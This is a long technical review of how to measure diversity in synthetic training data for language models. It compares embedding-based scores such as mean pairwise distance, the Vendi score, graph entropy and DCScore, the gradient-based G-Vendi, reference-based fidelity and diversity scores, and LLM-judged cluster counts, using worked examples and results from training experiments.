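The score is highest when every text is equally far from all the others. (The logarithms here are natural ones.)

Zhu and colleagues' DCScore treats diversity as a classification task. Given text *i*, a classifier has to pick it out of the whole set, and it chooses text *j* with probability

*P*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/τ)

DCScore = Σᵢ *P*ᵢᵢ

The score adds up the probabilities of a correct choice, which are high when texts are easy to tell apart. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the choice.

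The Vendi score, which *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapted from a measure of species diversity in ecology, starts with a table of all the similarities, each divided by *n*. From this table a program computes *n* numbers called eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. They add up to 1, and each gives the share of the data that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

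For two texts with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. If the texts are unrelated and *s* is 0, both eigenvalues are one half and the score is 2. If *s* is 0.96, the eigenvalues are 0.98 and 0.02 and the score is 1.10, so the near-copy counts as about a tenth of a new text. The formula also works with other similarity measures, including similarity between loss gradients.

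### Ten groups and fifty groups

To see how differently these scores behave, suppose that 1,000 texts fall into groups of equal size. Texts in the same group have identical embeddings, and embeddings from different groups are orthogonal (at right angles), so every distance is either 0 or 1.

| Score | 10 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Vendi score | 10 | 50 |
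| Chamfer distance | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum spanning tree length | 9 | 49 |
| Graph entropy | 6,802 | 6,888 |
| DCScore, τ = 1 | 2.32 | 2.63 |
| DCScore, τ = 0.1 | 10.0 | 49.9 |

With *k* groups, two random texts share a group with probability about 1/*k*, so the mean pairwise distance is about 1 − 1/*k*. Going from 10 groups to 50 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98. For the Vendi score, *k* directions each have a share of 1/*k*, so the score is exactly *k*.

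This compression can mislead a reader, but it is easy to undo, because 1/(1 − MPD) also gives the number of groups, *k*. In this example, *k* is the effective number of distinct examples.

The two scores differ when the groups are unequal. If 1,000 texts fall into 51 groups, one with 500 texts and the other 50 with 10 each, the converted mean distance is only 3.9 because the large group accounts for most of the matching pairs. The Vendi score is 14.1. The converted mean distance would be more useful to a developer worried about one dominant template, and the Vendi score to one who cares about rare content.

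A more serious flaw of mean pairwise distance, noted in *Measuring Diversity* (2024), is that a set full of duplicates can reach the highest possible average. With cosine distance, 500 copies of one text and 500 copies of another whose embedding points the opposite way have a mean distance of 1.00, higher than that of the fifty groups. (The Vendi score with cosine similarity understates the set's diversity, giving 1, because it treats opposite directions as the same.) Embeddings of real texts are seldom so opposed, but the example shows that a set with very little content can have a high average. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) argues that the Vendi score registers several tight clusters of near-duplicates better than an average over pairs does.

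Chamfer distance is 0 in both columns because every text has an exact copy, so it shows the copying but not the difference in range. The tree connects *k* groups with *k* − 1 lines of length 1, so its length is always *k* − 1.

Graph entropy rises by little more than 1%. It also depends only on the proportions between distances, so multiplying all of them by the same factor leaves it unchanged. A thousand rewordings of one problem, each at a distance of 0.01 from all the rest, would score 6.908, the maximum for 1,000 texts, and so would a thousand unrelated texts.

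DCScore depends heavily on its temperature, τ. Zhu and colleagues describe the score as an effective number that runs from 1 for identical texts to *n* for *n* completely distinct ones. But with cosine similarity and τ = 1, it can't exceed about 2.72 for orthogonal groups of texts, no matter how many groups there are. It comes close to the number of groups only when τ is low.

### Why a mean distance is not a count

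In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) reported a mean distance of 0.9713 for human answers and 0.9507 for synthetic ones, and called the gap modest. If the answers formed equal, orthogonal groups of identical texts, these distances would convert to about 35 groups for the human answers and 20 for the synthetic ones, which would be a large difference.

Real embeddings meet neither condition. Texts about the same thing are not identical, and texts about different things usually still have some similarity. If the average similarity is *a* within groups and *b* between them, then for *k* equal groups

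1 − MPD ≈ *b* + (*a* − *b*)/*k*

The figures of 35 and 20 assume that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. If *b* is 0.02 instead, the same scores correspond to about 113 and 33 groups. If *b* is 0 but *a* is 0.5, they correspond to 17 and 10. All these cases give the same mean distances, and *b* may well differ between the two data sets, since a model that writes every answer in the same tone makes unrelated answers more similar.

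*emb-diversity* reports test data that are far from the ideal case, in which the mean distance and the Vendi score give the same number of groups. For 1,000 short passages from news, scientific abstracts, GitHub and YouTube, the mean distance was 0.952, which would correspond to about 21 orthogonal groups, but the Vendi score was 203. For news alone, the mean distance would correspond to 5 groups, and the Vendi score was 90. Real passages from one source differ in many small ways, which add up in the Vendi score but hardly affect the mean distance. Neither 21 nor 203 is the number of distinct passages, which could be 1,000.

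The Vendi score also has a ceiling. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so with cosine similarity the score cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding. The popular embedding model MiniLM produces embeddings of 384 numbers, so a million entirely different problems would score at most 384. This makes the score unusable for counting the distinct examples in a large corpus. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) uses such a ceiling to compare image collections of unequal size. Its embeddings have 1,024 numbers, which limits how much larger collections gain from their size, though it acknowledges that some bias may remain.

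### EmbDivBench

Scores that are inaccurate as counts may still rank data sets correctly, and most developers only need to know which of two data sets is more diverse. Su and colleagues used a benchmark called EmbDivBench to test whether such scores rank data sets correctly. They collected 21 embedding-based measures and found the literature hard to compare, partly because papers use the same name for different measures. "Remote-Clique", for example, means the sum of pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.

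For each of the three properties, variety, balance and disparity, the researchers built a sequence of five data sets in which that property increases while the other two stay fixed. Each data set has 10,000 items. To vary variety, they used 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 categories of equal size. To vary balance, they kept 50 categories and changed how the items were distributed, from equal shares to a set in which one category has half of the items and the next four together have 30%. To vary disparity, they kept 50 categories but drew them from 10 to 50 broader families, on the assumption that categories from different families lie further apart.

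They did this with simulated and natural data. The simulated data consists of points scattered around category centres, which are scattered around family centres. Using points instead of text gives exact control and removes any influence of an embedding model. The natural data consists of sentences of 100 to 300 characters from English Wikipedia, with topics as categories and broader domains as families. To choose domains and topics that were far apart, the researchers embedded the candidates' names and repeatedly picked the one furthest from those already chosen.

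The researchers then used each measure to score the five data sets in a sequence, without giving it the categories. They compared the resulting ranking with the correct one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. With five data sets, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9. They repeated every sequence with five random seeds and averaged the results.

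Six measures passed on simulated data, averaging at least 0.9 for all three properties with little variation between seeds: graph entropy, the Vendi score, Rényi kernel entropy, DCScore, mean pairwise distance and log-determinant. Rényi kernel entropy is a relative of the Vendi score that gives more weight to large groups, and log-determinant measures the volume that the embeddings span. These tests used 384 dimensions. Graph entropy, the Vendi score, Rényi kernel entropy and DCScore also passed at 256, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, but mean pairwise distance failed at 256 and 1,024.

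No measure passed on Wikipedia text, where the scores below come from MiniLM embeddings.

| Measure | Passed on simulated data (384 dimensions) | Average correlation on text | Computing time (mean distance = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph entropy | yes | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Cluster inertia | no | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| Chamfer distance | no | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Vendi score | yes | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Mean pairwise distance | yes | roughly 0.5 | 1.00 |

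Cluster inertia is the sum of the squared distances from each text's embedding to the centre of its cluster. This test used 200 clusters. The worst of the 21 measures was the area the embeddings cover when reduced to two dimensions.

Mean pairwise distance is the most widely used of these measures, but it was far from the best. It often ranked the less diverse data set as more diverse. Its narrow scale cannot explain these errors, because a rank correlation depends only on order.

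Disparity was the hardest property to detect in both kinds of data. Log-determinant ranked it perfectly in the simulation but reached only 0.24 on text. No measure responded to only one property, so a developer can't tell from a higher score whether a data set has more topics, more even coverage or topics that are further apart.

### Changing the embedding model

Su and colleagues repeated the text experiments with two larger semantic embedding models, Qwen3 and E5. Graph-based measures remained the strongest group on average, and those that only combine distances remained the weakest. Results for individual measures depended more on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance ranked both variety and balance poorly with MiniLM, ranked balance well but variety poorly with E5, and ranked both reasonably well with Qwen3. Graph entropy scored 0.80 on disparity with MiniLM but only 0.50 with Qwen3.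 As expected, no measure could detect differences in topic from an embedding trained on style.

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found more agreement. It used five embedding models to compute Vendi scores for ideas written by the language model Qwen3-8B. MiniLM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from the other four. This result covers only one generator and one task. Agreement between embeddings also doesn't prove that the shared ranking is correct, since all five could respond to the same superficial feature. Still, a conclusion that holds across different embeddings is safer than one that depends on MiniLM alone.

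### Choosing a measure

Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance. They recommend Chamfer distance or minimum spanning tree length for variety, graph entropy for balance, and minimum spanning tree length for disparity. For disparity, tree length averaged 0.70 across the three semantic embedding models and graph entropy averaged 0.61, so even the recommended measure is only moderately reliable. For a single overall score, they suggest graph entropy, followed by the Vendi score, which takes much less computation.

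For synthetic data, there are reasons to reverse that last ranking. Graph entropy gives a tight cluster of rewordings the same score as a wide spread of topics if the distances within each are in the same proportions. The benchmark doesn't test for this weakness, because none of its sequences shrinks all distances together. Graph entropy values are also hard to interpret. In an *emb-diversity* experiment, replacing part of a news sample with scientific abstracts lowered graph entropy from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5 but raised the Vendi score from 90 to 138.

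Su and colleagues list several limits of their work. The benchmark needs clear categories, which properties such as formality don't have. When one of the researchers checked 750 Wikipedia sentences, 17.9% did not support their assigned topic. The error rate did not rise or fall consistently with diversity, so the errors should make all measures look worse rather than favour some. Different domains can also contain similar topics, such as "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician". The tests cover only single English sentences, use one setting for each measure, and check the order of the scores but not whether the gaps between them are meaningful.

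The benchmark varies the number of topics but not the amount of rewording, which matters more for synthetic data. A measure that distinguishes 10 topics from 50 may still fail to distinguish 1,000 distinct problems from 10 problems with 99 rewrites each. Developers can check a measure on their own data by building sets of the same total size from different numbers of seeds, as Wang and colleagues did, and seeing whether the measure ranks them correctly.

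Another way to screen measures is to check them against mathematical requirements. *Measuring Diversity* proposes three: the score must rise when any distance increases while the others stay fixed, it must rise when something new replaces a duplicate, and it must not jump when distances change slightly. Mean pairwise distance fails the second requirement, and graph entropy fails the first because increasing every distance by the same proportion does not change the score. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) introduces a measure that provably meets all three for points in Euclidean space. Su and colleagues did not test these requirements, and they note that a measure can meet them and still respond weakly to changes in real text.

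### Having a language model count clusters

Even a reliable score doesn't show what a data set lacks. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) calls cosine distances coarse for this reason and also measures how much of a taxonomy (a tree of topics) the data covers. A language model can also propose the categories.

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, published an early version of this idea. They first showed GPT-4 five random texts at a time and asked for attributes and scoring scales that would separate texts into clusters, repeating this 100 times. Further prompts merged the answers into one list of criteria, such as subject domain or density of technical terms. The model then received ten random texts, sorted them into clusters by these criteria and gave a reason for each cluster. Another prompt asked whether each cluster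 was valid. The researchers repeated the sorting 5,000 times and computed

*D* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *C*ᵢ/*S*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of batches, *C*ᵢ the number of clusters in batch *i* and *S*ᵢ the number of texts per cluster. If ten texts form four clusters, the average size is 2.5 and the batch scores 1.6. If they form eight, it scores 6.4, so doubling the number of clusters quadruples the score.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on textbook-style passages that GPT-4o had written about 100,000 or 300,000 topics. Their score was generally higher with 300,000 topics, whereas the score from ordinary clustering of embeddings was lower. For a given number of topics, their score rose when they went from 10 to 20 passages per topic and fell from 20 to 30, which is consistent with later passages repeating earlier ones.

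The score was fairly stable when the researchers changed the judge, ranging from 3.76 with Llama 3.1 to 3.99 with GPT-4. It was much less stable when they changed the procedure. It fell to 2.67 with hand-written criteria and no validity check, and it was 5.12 with 5 texts per batch, 3.99 with 10 and 3.13 with 20. The 5.12 is odd because five texts can score at most 5 if each belongs to exactly one cluster. Either some clusters overlapped or left texts out, or the calculation differed from the printed formula.

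With small batches, the method almost never detects duplicates in a large corpus. Suppose a million texts contain 10,000 distinct problems, with 100 versions of each. Ten random texts will include two versions of the same problem only about 0.45% of the time. With 100,000 distinct problems and 10 versions of each, this falls to about 0.04%. A judge that grouped only true duplicates would give both collections a score of almost 10. Scores near 4 must therefore come from broader similarities, such as a shared subject or style. Chen and colleagues used small batches because models at the time performed worse on longer inputs. Newer models can handle larger batches, but their scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

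The prompts can also raise the score. They call for criteria that "better discriminate between clusters", which encourages the model to look for differences, and some of the resulting criteria concern wording. A plain and a technical version of the same explanation could therefore end up in separate clusters. The validity check can reject texts that the model wrongly grouped together, but it doesn't correct wrong separations like this one, because its prompt requires the model to accept every cluster that contains a single text.

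Because the criteria come from the data, they can also change from one data set to the next. Even on the same data, different numbers of texts and rounds produced different leading criteria, including narrative structure in one run and interdisciplinary relevance in another. To compare two data sets, a developer should write or generate the criteria once, then use them with the same prompts, model and batch size for both.

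## Checking which diversity improves a trained model

Two diversity scores can rank the same data sets in opposite orders, and a developer can't tell from the scores alone which ranking to trust. If the data is for training, the developer can train models on the data sets and see which score better predicts how well the models perform.

### How the test works

The size and quality of a training set both affect the trained model, so a test of diversity has to hold them fixed. Researchers usually generate one large pool of examples with a single method, then draw many sets of equal size from it, some varied and some repetitive. They compute each diversity score for every set, train a fresh copy of the same model on each set, and test all the copies on the same problems. A diversity score is good if it ranks the sets in nearly the same order as the test results.

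A high correlation shows that the score would have been a useful guide for choosing among those sets, but not that diversity caused the better results. A method that picks varied examples may also pick harder problems or longer solutions, and either could explain the improvement. The correlation also depends on how much the sets differ. If some contain near-copies and others contain widely varied examples, even a crude score will separate them, but developers often have to choose between sets that are much more alike.

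### How G-Vendi works

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, ran this test on a large scale and introduced a new score, G-Vendi, which is a Vendi score computed from loss gradients instead of embeddings. The idea comes from an approximation. If a model takes one small training step on example *z*, its loss on a test example *z*′ falls by about

η × (gradient of *z*) · (gradient of *z*′)

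where η is the size of the step. An example therefore helps with test problems whose gradients point in a similar direction to its own. A developer who doesn't know what problems the model will face can choose examples whose gradients point in many directions, so that some of them are likely to help.

Jung and colleagues first compute gradients with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they do not train any further. For each problem *x* with solution *y*, they take the gradient of −log *P*(*y* | *x*), the loss on the solution given the problem. They then divide the gradient by its length to keep only its direction.

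Half a billion numbers per example are too many to store for a large data set, so the second step, random projection, reduces them to 1,024. Each new number is the sum of all the entries in the gradient, each with a randomly chosen plus or minus sign. The choice of signs is the same for every example. After rescaling, the similarity between two examples is nearly unchanged, with a typical error of about 0.03 for unrelated gradients.

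The third step puts the similarities between all *n* examples into a table and divides them by *n*. The last step computes the table's eigenvalues and takes the exponential of their entropy, as for any Vendi score. If two of three examples have identical gradients and the third example's gradient is at right angles to theirs, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89.

The full table for 100,000 examples would have 10 billion entries, but a 1,024 by 1,024 table has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a program doesn't need to build the full one. As with embeddings, the number of dimensions limits the score, here to 1,024. Jung and colleagues describe G-Vendi as unbounded, but that is true only for the original gradients, before projection.

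### The 300 training runs

Jung and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples for training entailment models. They drew 300 sets from the two pools. The maths sets had 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples, and the entailment sets had 10,000 or 50,000.

Random draws from one pool all have about the same diversity, so the researchers had to build sets that differed in diversity. They made some sets more varied by clustering the pool and drawing evenly from the clusters, and others more repetitive by starting with a few examples and repeatedly adding similar ones. They also mixed sets together. They used gradients for some of these selections and embeddings for others.

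They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on each maths set and evaluated it on seven tests whose problems differed from those used to prompt the generator. Three extra points mean more on a hard test than on an easy one, so they divided the copy's accuracy on each test by that of a model trained on the whole pool, then averaged the seven ratios. A copy that scored 30% on a test where the full-pool model scored 40% would get a ratio of 0.75.

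The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the results. The maths figures are for sets of 100,000 examples.

| Score | Unfamiliar maths | Unfamiliar entailment | Familiar maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Skill entropy | 0.81 | not measured | 0.70 |
| Embedding Vendi score | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Two-word entropy | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
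| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 | −0.34 |

Skill entropy measures how evenly skills occur across the problems, using a language model to list the skills each problem requires. Two-word entropy measures how evenly two-word sequences occur. Perplexity measures how poorly a small model predicts the text. Higher perplexity was associated with worse results in maths but better results in entailment, so it would be a poor guide for a new task.

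If the scores and results roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.90 means that G-Vendi correctly ranks about 86% of randomly chosen pairs of sets. The embedding Vendi score would rank about 78% correctly, and two-word entropy about 77%. Two-word entropy does surprisingly well for a measure that only counts word pairs, perhaps because the most repetitive sets also repeat their wording.

On unfamiliar problems, models trained on 10,000 varied examples often outperformed models trained on 100,000 repetitive ones. Dataset size mattered more on problems like those used to prompt the generator.

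The correlation also depends on the choice of small model. On sets of 10,000 maths problems, it was 0.90 with the usual model and 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but only 0.77 with the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. With a poorly chosen small model, G-Vendi may be little better than an embedding score.

Selecting some sets by their gradients may have favoured G-Vendi, because those sets differ most in what it measures, but selecting others by their embeddings should have favoured the embedding scores in the same way. Jung and colleagues also warn that the correlation appears only when quality is carefully controlled, and that G-Vendi alone cannot compare data sets produced by different methods.

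### Many reasoning patterns or many personas

To see what G-Vendi responds to, the researchers generated two collections of 100,000 maths problems. Each prompt contained example problems and a persona. One collection drew on many example problems and few personas, so its reasoning patterns were varied but its topics and phrasing were narrow. The other did the reverse. The scores in this table are for samples of 10,000 problems.

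| | Many reasoning patterns | Many personas |
|---|---|---|
| Example problems used | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas used | 100 | 10,000 |
| Performance on unfamiliar tests | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Embedding Vendi score | 22.0 | 24.5 |

The embedding score ranked the two collections in the wrong order. With samples of 50,000, the performance gap grew to 21 points, but the embedding scores were 30.8 and 31.2, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The score no longer clearly ranked the worse collection higher, but it still did not reflect the large difference in training value.

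A problem about Pokémon cards shows why. Jenny has 6 cards, Orlando has 2 more than Jenny, and Richard has three times as many as Orlando. The nearest problem by embedding is also about Pokémon cards. The nearest by gradient is about lemons, but it has a similar chain of comparisons between people, and both problems end with a question about the total.

Jung and colleagues conclude that gradients reflect the reasoning needed to solve a problem, but the gradients may also reflect the wording of the solution. In each of their three printed examples, the solutions to the original problem and its gradient neighbour open in much the same way. For Jenny's cards and the lemons, both openings include a promise to solve the problem "step by step". A developer could test this by rewording the solutions without changing the reasoning. If G-Vendi rises a lot, it is partly measuring phrasing.

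### Generating data where gradients are sparse

Prismatic Synthesis, the paper's method, clusters the existing examples by their gradients, has a language model write new examples, and keeps only those that fall into clusters with few members. It then repeats the process with the larger collection. For their final data sets, Jung and colleagues set the number of clusters to 1% of the number of examples and kept new examples only if they fell into the smaller half of the clusters.

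Favouring examples with unusual gradients could fill a data set with mistakes, because a wrong solution may well have an unusual gradient. The researchers therefore had a model solve each maths problem three times and kept the problem only if at least two of the answers agreed. They also removed problems that matched or paraphrased test questions.

In a comparison using up to 100,000 problems, ordinary generation and generation with personas stopped improving the trained model at around 50,000 to 100,000 problems. Personas worked best below 5,000 problems, but their gains then levelled off. Prismatic Synthesis was still improving the model at 100,000.

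A model trained on the final set of a million problems averaged 75.3% on seven maths tests, compared with 72.8% for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a much larger teacher. This second comparison is weaker evidence for gradient diversity because the two training sets also differ in their problems, solutions and filtering. *Spokes* (2026) applies G-Vendi to selecting pretraining data, arguing that updates at right angles to one another interfere less, so the model learns more per step.

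### Why the value of a set is not the sum of its parts

Many selection methods score each example separately and keep the best ones. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* tests whether this is enough. It defines a group's value as how much adding it to the training data lowers a model's loss on a reference set. The researchers built groups whose members had nearly the same average value when added one at a time, but the values of the whole groups still varied widely.

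They then trained a model on groups of 128 reasoning problems and measured its average accuracy on six tests. Accuracy was 35.2% with groups chosen for their value as a whole, 33.5% with groups chosen for the average value of their members, and 34.2% with random groups. These gaps are small, but scoring examples one by one did no better here than choosing them at random. In a separate pretraining experiment, whole-group selection did better on tasks where the model wrote an answer, but multiple-choice scores were nearly the same for all methods. A developer who tests only with multiple choice could therefore conclude that diversity makes no difference.

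Gradient diversity, measured here as the average squared distance of the members' gradients from their mean, predicted how far a group's value was from the average value of its members. The rank correlation was 0.58 to 0.63, compared with at most 0.48 for the Vendi score. This does not confirm that varied gradients raise accuracy, since a group's value can be below its members' average as well as above it. But it shows where scoring members separately is least reliable. When the researchers measured the true value of only the 20% of groups with the most varied gradients, they found 75% of the groups in the top tenth, compared with 20% when they chose groups at random.

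### Comparing a data set with a reference set

G-Vendi measures how varied a set is, but not whether it covers what the model is meant to learn. A wide range of chemistry problems might score higher than a narrower range of arithmetic problems, even if the model is meant to learn arithmetic. The fidelity and diversity scores of Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a reference set. They are calculated from two ways of pairing generated texts with reference texts.

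One way to match generated texts to reference texts is to assign each generated text to its nearest reference text, even if many others go there too. Call the average distance *N*. Another way is to give every reference text an equal share of the generated texts, which means one each if the two sets are the same size. Call the lowest possible average distance under this rule *W*. Finding the matching that achieves it is called the optimal transport problem. *W* is never less than *N*, because the rule only removes options. The difference, *W* − *N*, is the average distance added by moving texts from crowded parts of the reference set to neglected ones.

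To put both distances on a common scale, Wang and colleagues divide them by κ, the average distance between two random draws from the reference set:

fidelity = exp(−*N*/κ)

diversity = exp(−(*W* − *N*)/κ)

Multiplying the two scores gives exp(−*W*/κ), so they split the total mismatch into a part due to unfamiliar content and a part due to uneven coverage.

Suppose half of a reference set is addition problems, all at position 0 on a line, and the other half is geometry problems, all at position 10. Two random draws come from different topics half the time, so κ is 5.

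| Generated set | *N* | *W* | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% at 0, 10% at 10 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| All at 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| All at −1 | 1 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Half at −1, half at 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| All at 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

In the second row, 40% of the texts have to move 10 units from addition to geometry, so *W* is 4. In the fourth and fifth rows, an equal shift away from the reference lowers fidelity by the same amount whether the set covers one topic or both, as intended.

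The last row shows a weakness of the diversity score, which is perfect even though every text is at position 5 and the set could be a single problem repeated thousands of times. The texts are equally far from both topics, so spreading them evenly between the two adds no distance. The low fidelity does indicate a problem, so a developer should never read the diversity score alone. A generator that produces bland text somewhere between the reference topics could have a milder form of this problem.

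Wang and colleagues first tested the scores on scientific papers and Wikipedia articles with known subjects. They made ten collections and increased the number of subjects in each from one to ten. Diversity rose in all ten, while fidelity mostly stayed level.

### Fewer seeds, lower accuracy

They then scored seven sets of rewritten problems, nearly equal in size. The original problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems with about 7,400 training examples. The narrowest set used 0.1% of the training problems, or about 7 seed problems, with 999 rewrites of each. The broadest used 10%, with 9 rewrites of each. GPT-4.1 wrote the new problems and GPT-5.2 solved them. If an answer was not a positive whole number, GPT-5.4 changed the numbers in the problem.

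Sets with fewer seeds had lower diversity scores, and Llama-3.2-1B models trained on them did worse on the GSM8K test. Across the seven sets, accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with diversity and −0.67 with fidelity, but the correlation with fidelity was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write one new problem from each GSM8K training problem and used only these new problems as the reference set. People wrote the original problems, and GPT-4.1 has a different style, so every synthetic set would have been far from the originals on style alone. This would have obscured the differences in mathematical content. A model trained on the reference set did better than one trained on the original problems, so the rewriting had not made the data worse for training.

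The correlation of 0.97 is high, but it comes from only seven points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to nearly 1. Only the number of seeds changed between points, so any score that rises steadily with that number would have done well. These results therefore don't show that this score is a better predictor than G-Vendi, whose correlation of 0.90 comes from sets that differed in many ways.

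The experiment was also an easier test than the one with personas. Every set used the same request to GPT-4.1 for creative names and contexts, so nothing deliberately made the narrow sets look more varied. In the persona experiment, the collection with less varied reasoning had more varied topics, which made the embedding score misleading. Wang and colleagues' scores also rely on embeddings and have not been tested on data like that.

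### Varied arguments in function calls

The useful kind of diversity depends on the task. In function calling, a model turns a request such as "How is Apple's stock doing?" into a command with a function name and arguments, here the stock symbol AAPL. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* that generated data covers many functions but tends to repeat the most common arguments. For instance, US dollars dominate the currencies in the existing ToolACE data set.

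The method chooses the arguments first, then writes a request to match. At each stage, a model proposes several candidates, and the program keeps those that pass a validity check and would add the most diversity to the existing collection. For requests, the model also receives its earlier candidates' scores and revises its own instructions.

The researchers drew 20 values for each type of argument, such as a city or a currency, grouped similar values and measured the entropy of the groups. Their data averaged 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 values, so almost no two values were alike. ToolACE averaged 3.44 bits, equivalent to about 11 equally common values, even after a language model had swapped in alternatives. The method was designed to raise this measure, so the result is not independent evidence, but the new data also scored as more diverse on a measure based on compression.

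Greenstein and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on equal-sized samples of about 1,800 examples each. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, accuracy was 85.2% with their data, 77.8% with ToolACE and 77.1% with APIGen, another existing data set. Without this fine-tuning, it was 38.3%.

Diversity may explain some of the gain, but the data sets differ in other ways. For example, the new data includes wrong functions designed to be tempting, which could teach a model to choose more carefully. The model trained on the new data was also the worst of the three at recognizing when to call no function. To isolate the effect of argument diversity, a developer could train one model on the new data and another on a copy in which common values replace the rare ones.

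### Varied instructions and varied answers

Data for chat assistants consists of instructions and responses. In *From Macro to Micro* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues compared varying the instructions with varying the responses. They started with 117,000 instructions and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write all the responses to keep quality even. From these they built sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples, varying the topics, the descriptive tags or the tokens in either the instructions or the responses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set, and a judge compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on a random set of 10,000 examples. A score of 50 meant a tie.

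Going from the least to the most varied response tokens raised the score by about 5 points with 10,000 examples and 10 with 30,000. More varied instruction tokens lowered it by 2 to 5 points. More varied topics and tags raised it, but mostly by less than response tokens did. The researchers suggest that response tokens matter most because the model learns to predict the responses and not the instructions.

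The judge was the same model that had written the training responses, so a high score could partly reflect how well the trained model imitated the judge, though the researchers report that other judges gave consistent results. A second problem is that sets with longer responses scored higher, with a correlation of 0.73. When the researchers held responses to about 500 tokens, token diversity still helped. But when they varied whole words instead of tokens, the benefit was no longer clear, which is hard to explain if a broader vocabulary is what helps.

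Ordinary diversity measures predicted the score poorly. The average embedding distance between responses correlated with the score at −0.44, and Self-BLEU between instructions at 0.42. A higher Self-BLEU means more overlap, so less diverse instructions went with higher scores, although the paper presents this figure as support for diverse instructions.

### Are all fidelity and diversity metrics flawed?

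Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that all current fidelity and diversity metrics for generated data are flawed. They tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics, which compare generated data with real data, on simple artificial data for which the right answer is known. None of the six diversity metrics met more than 13 of 30 criteria.

In one test, the real data forms two separate groups and the generated data forms one wide group that covers both. None of the diversity metrics behaved correctly as the researchers varied this setup. In another test, the real and generated data differ greatly in one dimension and match in many others. All the metrics missed the difference because the matching dimensions outweighed it. The same could happen with text if a few dimensions of an embedding reflect the reasoning in a problem and hundreds reflect its topic and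 style.

Räisä and colleagues argue that tests on artificial data are informative even though the data is simple, because a metric that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They accept that an imperfect metric can be useful, but say that users need to know which failures could affect their own data.

The word "all" in their title is too broad for the scores discussed here. They did not test the Vendi score or G-Vendi, which use no reference set, and Wang and colleagues' scores came later. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) also proposes new metrics in response to the criticism. However, the repeated problem at position 5 shows that Wang and colleagues' diversity score can fail in a similar way to the older ones.

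The criticism applies most strongly to absolute judgements. A diversity score of 0.9 does not show that a data set is varied enough, because the best achievable score can depend on the number of dimensions and the size of the data set. Räisä and colleagues found that all six pairs changed with the amount of data, and many still changed at around 10,000 examples.

Comparisons between data sets are more reliable, and the training experiments rely only on these. The persona experiment shows that such comparisons can still be wrong, so a developer who checks a diversity score on maths problems should include a set with varied stories but repetitive reasoning.

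## Estimating how many distinct examples a large corpus holds

A developer can rank two data sets correctly without knowing how many distinct examples either one holds. Comparing every pair of texts could give the count for a small collection, but 100 million documents form about 5 quadrillion pairs. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, estimate the number from a sample. They also argue that the number depends on the model being trained, because two documents can be duplicates for a large model but not for a small one.

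### When a translation becomes a duplicate

To test this, the researchers took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, and cut each to at most 2,000 tokens. They made six altered versions of every document: translations into Chinese, French and German, and copies with about 5% of characters replaced, about 5% of words deleted, or every other character capitalised. For a range of models, they computed the loss gradient of each text and measured the cosine similarity between each original's gradient and those of its altered versions. They used pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline.

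In the weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to their originals than unrelated English documents, and the gradients mostly reflected language and capitalisation. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer than the unrelated documents. The same change happened during training. Early on, gradient similarity ranked an altered version above an unrelated document only about half the time, no better than guessing. The ranking improved with training, and larger models needed fewer steps to reach a given level.

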